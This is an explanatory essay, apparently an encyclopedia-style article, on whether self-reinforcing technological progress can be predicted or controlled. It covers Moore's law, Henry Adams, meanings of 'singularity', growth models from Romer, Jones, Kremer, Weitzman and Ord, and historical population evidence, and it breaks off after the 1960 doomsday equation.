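# Self-reinforcing technological progress and the claim that its future cannot be predicted or controlled

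## The claim and its three parts

Technological progress is growth in the stock of methods people have for getting things done, from growing wheat to making computer chips. Nobody can count methods directly, so economists and historians usually track them through output, population or the performance of particular machines. Much of this progress seems to feed on itself, because better tools help people make better tools and a richer society can pay more people to invent. Many writers go further and conclude that technology is moving rapidly towards a future that nobody can predict or control.

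That conclusion contains three claims. Self-reinforcement means that past progress makes further progress easier or faster. Unpredictability means that nobody can tell where the process will lead, and uncontrollability means that nobody can change its course on purpose. Each claim needs its own argument, though writers who accept self-reinforcement often assume the other two follow from it. Evidence for one claim sometimes counts against another.

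### Growth, feedback and control

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, usually a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity that grows at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows at 7 percent doubles in about ten. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate, and with it the doubling time, stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account that pays 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to double. But ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by a little over a million. If the percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the growth is super-exponential. People call both patterns "accelerating", which causes confusion later on.

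A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. A savings account has one because this year's interest earns interest next year. The speed of growth depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. It can rise simply because more people are working with more machines, so economists try to subtract that part of the growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when capital (machines, buildings and so on) grows by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent. Under the common assumption that capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds, the extra inputs account for 1 + 1 = 2 percentage points of growth. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do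 not explain. It is only a rough measure of technical progress because it also includes the effects of better management, shifts between industries and errors in the data.

Finally, control means the ability of a person or institution to deliberately change which technologies people develop, when they develop them, or how they use them. It comes in degrees. A government that cannot stop an invention may still delay it by ten years or restrict who may buy it. "Nobody controls technology" can mean that no one is in charge of the whole, which is plainly true. It can also mean that no one could deliberately change any important part of it, a much stronger claim that needs much more evidence.

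### How the claims come apart

The standard example of fast and predictable progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, now usually given as two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* traces it to a paper by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, when it implied 65,000 components per chip, and the forecast held. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke the growth down by source to see whether it could last. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 and finer lines a factor of about 32, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuit design. Moore thought better design could add perhaps only another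 factor of four, and so predicted that doubling would slow from every year to every two years by the end of the decade.

Processors now carry tens of billions of transistors, according to *Moore's Law*, a history from the engineering association IEEE. That is seventeen to twenty further doublings in about fifty years, a bit slower than Moore's revised pace but close for a forecast of that length. Chip-making surely involves feedback, since engineers design new chips on computers built from old ones. So a self-reinforcing process can be forecast for decades.

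Moore forecast only a component count. Someone who trusted the trend in 1965 could have known roughly how dense a chip would be in 2000 without having any idea that people would use it to search the web. The trend may also have been predictable partly because firms worked to maintain it. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the law as a "golden rule for the semiconductor industry", and firms that plan their investments around a trend help to keep it going.

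Other processes can be predicted but not stopped. An eclipse is the clearest example. Demographers can also predict with fair confidence how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in 2050, because those people are already adults, but governments can do little to change that number.

Something can also be controlled without being predicted. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell went further in his 1873 essay on determinism and free will, connecting unpredictability with influence. He called a system unstable when a tiny difference in its present state can produce a large difference later, as with a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. At such "singular points", prediction fails without perfect knowledge, but a small push also has the greatest effect. Maxwell held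 that all great human achievements depend on using these points.

To push the rock usefully, a person still has to know something about which way it will go. People can control something without knowing what would happen if nobody acted, but they need some idea of what their own actions will do. They need less foresight when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. A thermostat is close to the most favourable case because it meets both conditions.

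Self-reinforcement affects prediction in one respect: compounding magnifies small errors. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year for a century reaches about seven times its original size, and one that grows at 3 percent reaches about nineteen times. A forecaster who is wrong by one percentage point therefore misses the final size by a factor of more than two and a half. This makes long forecasts less precise but not worthless.

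### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

An early version of the combined claim comes from the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his memoir, he proposed to measure progress by the power that people got from coal. By his reckoning, it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. An Atlantic steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was close enough. He had once expected such growth to stop when coal ran short, but according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, the electric dynamos he saw at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair made him doubt this.

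Steady doubling every ten years is exponential growth of about 7 percent a year. To show acceleration in the stricter sense of a rising growth rate, Adams had to show that growth was slower before 1800, but he had no figures for that period. He suggested a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and remarked that the choice mattered little until one admitted the acceleration itself. This argument is weak because the acceleration was what he had to show.

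Adams wrote that nobody could expect the law to "relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", and in the preceding chapter, *A Dynamic Theory of History*, he described the forces of nature as capturing man, rather than the reverse. Yet he also wrote that every American alive in 2000 would know how to "control unlimited power". The two statements are compatible if controlling energy is distinct from controlling the process that supplies it, just as a driver controls a car but not the spread of cars around the world. Adams made a similar distinction about prediction. He was confident about the rate of progress, and equally confident that the Americans of 2000 would think in ways no earlier mind could imagine.

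The rate did not hold through the twentieth century. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied the power in use about a thousandfold, but world energy consumption rose roughly tenfold. More efficient engines account for only part of the difference.

Adams then tried to date the end of the process. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where water turns to steam at a critical point. He supposed that human thought had passed through a Religious Phase of some 90,000 years and then a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. Since 300 is the square root of 90,000, he took the square root of 300 to get an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years, ending in 1917. Another square root gave an Ethereal Phase of about four years, which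 would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase had another century to run, the end would come in about 2025.

Both dates have passed. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics within a few years of the earlier one, and research continued through the later one, so the only firm part of Adams's forecast was wrong. He had hedged on what would follow, allowing for either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces.

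The arithmetic could not have worked anyway, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit of measurement. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the same rule gives an Electric Phase of five years when applied to months and about fifty-five years when applied to decades. The rule also has no end point. Repeated square roots of 17.5 shrink towards 1, so the phases would go on indefinitely at about a year each, but Adams stopped counting after the Ethereal one. A 2023 essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, still called "the Adams curve" a basic fact of contemporary life.

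### From von Neumann to the present

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Von Neumann, Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician, had helped to found game theory and modern computing, and in 1955 he had published an essay on the dangers of technology. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

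Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it is weak support. Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation he did not date, and he gave no argument. When he sent a first draft of the article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) apologised that it was "written in haste". He also gave a mixed account of von Neumann as a forecaster. He wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, which never came.

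In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design still better machines. The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to Good's idea. He predicted a runaway "beyond any hope of control", though he allowed that people remain free to set its initial conditions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that effective technologies attract more resources, so that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises this "law of accelerating returns". More recently, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, divides the feedback that AI might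 create into three loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Delays are shortest in software and longest in building new chip factories.

### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. For the purpose of sorting out the combined claim, three matter most.

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where an equation goes to infinity. Suppose a quantity doubles in 100 years, again in 50, then in 25, and so on. The intervals add up to 200 years, so the quantity would double infinitely many times within that period. No real population or economy can do this, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. But an equation of this kind may still fit well for a long time, so the infinity is not enough reason to dismiss the whole subject, as critics have sometimes done. It means that some factor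 missing from the equation must change the growth before the 200 years are up, but it doesn't show what that factor will be.

(Ulam's phrase, oddly, doesn't fit this sense if one takes it literally. Near an "essential singularity" a mathematical function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value; a function that just shoots off to infinity has a "pole". Whether von Neumann had the technical term in mind, Ulam gave no hint.)

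Other writers, including Vinge, use "singularity" to mean a horizon, a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything useful. Where that horizon lies depends on the observer. In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, the philosopher Bostrom (1997) noted the awkward consequence that if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even amid an explosion of computing power and runaway feedback.

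The third meaning is a break in human affairs. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Ulam's sentence fits this meaning best. Such a break does not require anything to become infinite, and people could foresee it and even plan for it.

Writers who mix these meanings can contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, separated three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Their strong forms conflict, although their modest forms support one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that the trend stays smooth. The strong event horizon view rules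 out any such forecast, and the strong intelligence explosion view implies that progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve.

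## How technology can speed up its own growth

A trend like Moore's law can carry on, steepen or flatten out, depending on how much each round of progress adds to the next. The simplest way to write this down uses one quantity and two constants. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is calculus notation for the amount A gains per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. If r is 0, A drops out of the right side and the gain is the same every year, so there is no feedback. Any r above 0 gives some feedback. Doubling A multiplies the yearly gain by about 1.4 if r is 0.5 (diminishing returns), by 2 if r is 1 (constant returns), and by about 2.8 if r is 1.5 (increasing returns).

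Take k = 0.02 and start A at 1, so that technology begins by growing at 2 percent a year in every case.

| | A after 10 years | after 50 | after 90 | after 99 | Growth rate in year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1% |
| r = 1 | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 2% |
| r = 1.5 | 1.23 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 20% |

For r = 1.5, the exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t/100)², where t is the number of years. As t approaches 100, the bracket shrinks to zero and A goes to infinity. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called singular growth, and the kind this equation produces is also known as hyperbolic growth.

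In all three rows, technology helps to produce more technology. With r = 0.5, the yearly gain nearly doubles over the 90 years, but the percentage growth rate falls by about half and each doubling takes longer than the one before (41 years, then 59). With r = 1, every doubling takes 35 years. With r = 1.5, the doublings take 29 years, 21, 15, 10 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into a century. Technology can therefore feed on itself without its growth rate rising, because whether the rate rises depends on the returns.

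Singular growth does not have to be fast either. In this equation, any r above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, but with r = 1.001 and the same k, this takes 50,000 years.

### Research labour and past ideas

A single exponent lumps together several things that economists prefer to separate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, started from a model that the economist Paul Romer had published in 1990. In Romer's model researchers produce new ideas, and each researcher's output is proportional to the stock of ideas that already exists:

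dA/dt = δ × L × A

L is the amount of research labour, which Romer measured by education and training rather than by number of people, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is. A appears on the right side of the equation because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. An engineer today may have had no more schooling than one a century ago, but can draw on a hundred more years of other people's solutions.

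If L stays fixed, this is the r = 1 case, and technology grows exponentially at the rate δL. The exponent on A has to be exactly 1 for that to happen, so endless steady growth goes into the model as an assumption. The equation also implies that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate, so a growing research workforce should make growth speed up. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a more general equation:

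dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. When more people work on the same problems, some of them make the same discoveries, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the output of ideas. The exponent φ (phi) is the effect of past ideas on new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier on balance, and negative if they make new ones harder because the easy ones have already been found. Romer's model sets both exponents to 1, but Jones thought a φ below 1 was more plausible.

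That small change alters the long run completely. With a fixed number of researchers and φ = 0.5, technology follows the slow row of the table. The percentage growth rate is now δL^λ divided by A^(1−φ), and as A rises the divisor rises with it. For growth to stay steady, the number of researchers has to rise fast enough to make up the difference, which works out as:

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of L) / (1 − φ)

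For example, if the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, technology eventually grows at 1.5 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still advances, but by a shrinking percentage each year. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of abstracts, Jones says roughly that long-run growth is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

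This rules out runaway growth only if L does not depend on A. Suppose better technology brings a proportional increase in research labour. Then L^λ × A^φ becomes A^(λ+φ). With the values above, the combined exponent is 1.25, which is enough for a singularity. Whether runaway growth can happen therefore depends largely on whether technology can create researchers.

### More people, more ideas

For most of history, technology sped up its own growth by feeding more people, who then invented more technology. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop using two assumptions.

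One of them comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population presses against the food supply. The amount of land is fixed, so when more people share it each of them produces less. Population rises when income per person is above some level and falls when it is below. For any given technology there is therefore just one population that the land can sustain. If p is the population and output is A × p^α, then income per person is A divided by p^(1−α), and holding income at the Malthusian level gives

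p = constant × A^(1/(1−α))

In this model, 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer called one third a generous estimate, judging partly from sharecropping contracts, in which the landlord usually gets less than half. With that figure, population rises as the cube of technology, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

The other assumption is that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them, because one person's use of an idea does not prevent another's. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, g × p, where p is population and g is a constant.

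Together, the two imply that population grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3 × g × p, so its growth rate is proportional to its size. A population of 200 million growing at 0.05 percent a year will grow at 0.1 percent when it reaches 400 million and at 0.2 percent when it reaches 800 million. The first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500 and the third 250, and population in the model becomes infinite after 2,000 years. In the opening equation, r is 4. Only one of those four powers of A comes from ideas helping to produce ideas, and the other three come from the extra people.

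The result also holds under weaker assumptions. Even if past ideas did not help research at all and each invention added only a fixed amount to A, population would still grow faster than exponentially. Its growth rate would rise with the two-thirds power of population instead of in direct proportion to it.

For ideas to produce the same acceleration without the extra people, φ would have to be about 4, which Kremer showed fits the modern record badly. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with φ = 4 that doubling should have made its growth rate eight times higher. Any φ above 1 implies a growth rate that climbs faster and faster. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so it should have risen by more than another 1.5 points in the twentieth, but it did not. Kremer also doubted that φ was once high and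 then dropped, because one discovery would then do less to bring on the next than it did before systematic science.

Kremer also estimated both exponents by fitting one equation to both the long rise of population and the modern rate of growth. He got 2/5 for past ideas and 6/5 for people. An exponent above 1 for people means that each person invents more in a bigger population, whereas duplicated work would make each person invent less. Specialisation and easier contact with other inventors may explain the increase. The exact figures deserve little weight because Kremer assumed the same exponents for early toolmakers and corporate laboratories.

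One objection is that populous countries have often been poor and not especially inventive. Part of the answer is that technology spreads, so the relevant population is that of the whole area in contact. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from anywhere. Crowding may also make people poorer, which may reduce their chance of inventing. Kremer calculated that a sudden rise in population would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. This problem does not arise in the loop itself, because population grows only after technology can support more people, and income stays the same.

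The loop breaks when better technology stops leading to more births. Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly, but people can only multiply so fast, while technology improves at an ever higher rate. Eventually population can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. This leads to more surviving children at low incomes, but at high incomes people have fewer because their time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth then slows without any famine or collapse, and if φ is below 1, technology eventually settles into the steady growth of Jones's equation, even if people don't run out of ideas.

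### Combining old ideas

Romer, Jones and Kremer all write the effect of past ideas as an exponent, which does not explain where the effect comes from. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, proposed that it comes from inventors combining old ideas into new ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. His example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of the light bulb before finding a filament that worked. A successful combination then becomes an ingredient for further inventions, as the light bulb did for desk lamps and headlights.

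*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, gives a worked example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1 percent of pairs are any good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. The total grows roughly exponentially for a few rounds, reaching about 1,900 ideas in the fifth. That leaves 1.6 million untested pairs, and once inventors have tested those, there are 153 million new ones.

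If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. The country could test 1.6 million pairs with less than a tenth of its income, but could not test 153 million in a year even if it spent everything. Once there are more pairs than the country can afford to test, the number of pairs no longer limits growth. Each useful idea raises income a little, the income pays for more tests, and the tests yield ideas in proportion, which is ordinary exponential growth. This is why Weitzman argued that people's capacity to process potential ideas into usable form, not the supply of ideas, ultimately limits growth.

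Weitzman's model gives a reason for growth to accelerate and a reason for the acceleration to stop. It is a much weaker guide to what follows, because steady growth depends on the success rate staying at 1 percent. Growth can halt if ideas become harder to combine, or become singular if combining them becomes easier.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones derived steady growth in a different way. If the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, one in two beats the best existing method when that method is only average. When the best method is one standard deviation above average, only about one in six does, and at five standard deviations inventors need more than three million attempts on average. The difficulty of finding an improvement grows explosively, but so does the number of combinations, and for many common distributions the two effects cancel out. The model's main weakness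 is its assumption that inventors can search through the combinations without using any resources. Just 266 ideas allow about as many combinations, counting those of every size, as there are atoms in the observable universe. If searching through them takes money or attention, as it surely must at some point, progress in this model slows down.

### How long a loop takes

In the equations of Romer, Jones and Kremer, feedback is continuous, so better technology immediately raises the rate of progress. Real feedback loops take time because, for example, engineers have to design a chip, manufacture it and put it into computers before anyone can use it to design the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how this delay affects runaway growth. He wrote about AI that helps to build better AI, but the mathematics applies to any feedback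 loop.

Ord first shows that growth can be super-exponential without being singular. The opening equation hides this possibility, because there any growth faster than exponential means an r above 1 and so ends in infinity. But consider

dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises with A, so growth is super-exponential. A takes about 2.3 units of time to grow from ten to ten billion, another 2.3 to reach a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and another 2.3 to reach a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. Every further tenfold increase in the number of zeros takes just as long, so A is finite at every date. With A² in place of A × log A, these stretches would shrink so quickly that their total would be finite. Growth would then be singular, meaning that A would reach infinity at a finite date.

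A formula like this could arise if A were the number of researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. In 2003 Kurzweil preferred it to formulas with a singularity because he thought a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge. In a continuous model, though, it describes a very narrow range of cases, and a little duplicated work or a few exhausted ideas would push growth out of that range.

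Technology stays finite at every date if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however steep the growth rule. Suppose that each round lasts a year and adds A² to the level of technology, A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after five years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one year. The version with yearly rounds never does, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

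So the rounds themselves have to shrink. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that A has no ceiling.

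Neither condition can make up for the other. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the lengths shrink only slightly faster, but their total is finite. Gains as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are then enough for a singularity.

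Ord illustrates the favourable case with a toy model that goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In the model, computers do all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the artificial researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's original version was more cautious. It began with computing costs that halved every four years and let a budget gradually buy more artificial researchers, so the date of infinity depended on the spending. Infinity came after about four and a half years on the highest of three budgets, eleven on the middle one and twenty-one on the lowest. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but expected at least a hundredfold growth in the eleven-year case.

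If the toy model has a minimum generation time, each round still doubles the speed, but the rounds get shorter only until they reach that minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | after 5 years | after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | | |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | about 540 million |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 512 |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4 | 4 | 32 |

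Only the top row still reaches infinity. In the others, growth is super-exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, then exponential at a pace set by the minimum round length. A minimum of three months rather than a year makes the machines about a million times faster by year ten, so for most practical purposes the length of the minimum matters more than whether there is one.

Ord thinks a floor is very likely. In AI, some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software that steers a model. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the whole, so they would probably run out of improvements, and overall progress would have to wait for the slow ones. Kremer's loop has a similar limit, because children take as long as ever to grow up even if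 technology improves ever faster.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as machines shorten each round of improvement, then become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off as the technology nears some limit. This process would not necessarily be slow or safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

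### Reading a growth curve

Ord warns that no finite period of data on returns can settle whether a process is heading for a singularity, because both conditions concern the whole infinite series of rounds. For example, if a capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, and ten percentage points more each month after that, it stays finite at every future date, even though the first few months look like the start of an explosion. Conversely, a long stretch of disappointing returns does not rule out a singularity if later returns are high enough.

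Ord still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as some evidence against it, and suggests that people also track how fast generation times are falling and how far they could fall. Even then, the trends would be hard to measure precisely enough. In the table for the opening equation, the three values of A after ten years are 1.21, 1.22 and 1.23. With an error of 2 percent, we could not tell slowing growth from growth that will reach infinity in another ninety years.

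How fast a technology seems to improve also depends on the choice of measure. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where progress has been roughly linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Taking logarithms can make super-exponential growth look slower, but it cannot remove a true singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, so does its logarithm.

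Changing how progress is measured can create or remove a point at which the curve becomes infinite. Suppose a machine gets 90 percent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. Its average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 in five years, reaches 100 in nine, and becomes infinite in the tenth. This curve is a hyperbola, though accuracy has only risen steadily from 90 to 100 percent. Ord sees the same risk in a popular measure from the research group METR, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. That figure could become infinite as soon as a system made no more mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it remained worse than people at other things.

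## The evidence that growth has accelerated for thousands of years

The historical record covers thousands of years instead of ten, but its errors are far larger than 2 percent. One standard database gives a margin of error of plus or minus 75 percent for the number of people alive in the year 1. The record can therefore show acceleration only where it is large enough to detect despite errors of that size.

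### The measures and their weaknesses

Stone tools provide the longest data series. Toolmakers got about 10 millimetres of cutting edge from a gram of stone with some of the oldest techniques and about 25 with some of the most advanced, according to Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology. The oldest known tools are more than three million years old, but even if the whole improvement took only one million years, it averaged less than 0.0001 percent a year. Archaeologists can check this measure on surviving tools, but it covers only one property of one kind of object.

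To measure growth over the last 12,000 years, most researchers use world population, assuming that better technology fed more people. Population estimates for about 200 BC onwards draw on Roman and Chinese censuses, while those for earlier periods draw on archaeology and anthropology. The stated margin of error in the Dutch database HYDE is 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC (reported in Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

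World output requires more guesswork, since it is population multiplied by income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated incomes for a handful of dates back to the year 1. DeLong (1998) estimated them back a million years by assuming that incomes and population growth had always moved together as they did between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures but rises from $404 to $494 in DeLong's. Roodman assumed $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier, and assumed that income followed population between Maddison's dates. In the resulting series, world income falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, when European incomes probably rose. Output series for the years before 1500 are therefore mostly population series combined with assumptions about income.

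Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because the researchers borrowed from one another. Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer used the same atlas, and DeLong used Kremer's figures.

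These data are hardly needed to show that growth has accelerated at least somewhat. In *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*, Romer started with an income of $40,000 per person in 2000 and calculated what earlier incomes would have been if growth had always been at the modern rate of 2 percent a year. Income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent per person, which is too little to live on. Faster growth in the past would imply an even lower income. The same reasoning applies to world population, which was 3 billion in 1960 and growing by about 2 percent a year. If it had always grown at that rate, there would have been only two people in about the year 890.

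So growth must once have been much slower. If bare survival takes something like $400 a year, income could have grown at 2 percent for only about 230 years before reaching $40,000. But this calculation doesn't show how the rate changed. A world with no growth until 1770 and 2 percent growth since would pass Romer's test, and so would one where growth sped up a little every century.

### Kremer's two tests

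Kremer thought the rate had risen all along, in step with population. The growth rates below are calculated from his population figures, which he took from the atlas, older estimates for the Stone Age, and United Nations statistics for most of the twentieth century.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1 to 4 | 0.0005% | 145,000 |
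| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.037% | 1,850 |
| 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073% | 950 |
| 1600–1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 120 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% | 80 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 37 |

To test the model formally, Kremer divided the last million years into 37 periods and found that population grew faster in those that began with more people. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Leaving out everything before 200 BC barely changed the slope. Three other sets of population estimates also gave a clear positive slope, though one had only five data points.

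Random errors in the data would tend to hide this relationship. If a historian underestimates the population in one year, growth over the next period seems to start from a small number and be fast, which is the opposite of the pattern Kremer was looking for. Errors in a consistent direction are a bigger problem, because someone who believes that growth sped up may fill gaps in the data with estimates that fit that belief. Kremer replied that McEvedy and Jones seemed to believe instead that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, so any bias should count against his model.

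The relationship is also less steady than the table suggests. In the simplest version of the test, Kremer added one period at a time. The link between population and growth was statistically significant by 4000 BC but disappeared as the Roman Empire declined. It returned around 1000, then disappeared again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty killed millions. When longer periods were given more weight, the link held throughout. I think the more serious problem is that, under any weighting, a single jump in growth in the eighteenth century would also produce a positive slope, because all the periods with large populations come after it.

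Kremer's second test avoids this difficulty because it compares places instead of periods. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have had more advanced technology by 1492.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
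|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The regions' technology followed the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither of those tools and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of lining up in this order.

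The comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had more plants and animals suited to farming, and over half of Australia is desert. Kremer's equation also fits the population densities poorly. With its constant set to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the real figure. The comparison is decent evidence that small, isolated populations invent less and can lose technologies they already have, but it is very weak evidence about the exact shape of world growth.

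### The doomsday equation

A much more precise claim about that shape came from three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that most animals get in each other's way as their numbers rise, whereas people communicate and join forces, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

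N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles whenever that number halves. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve.

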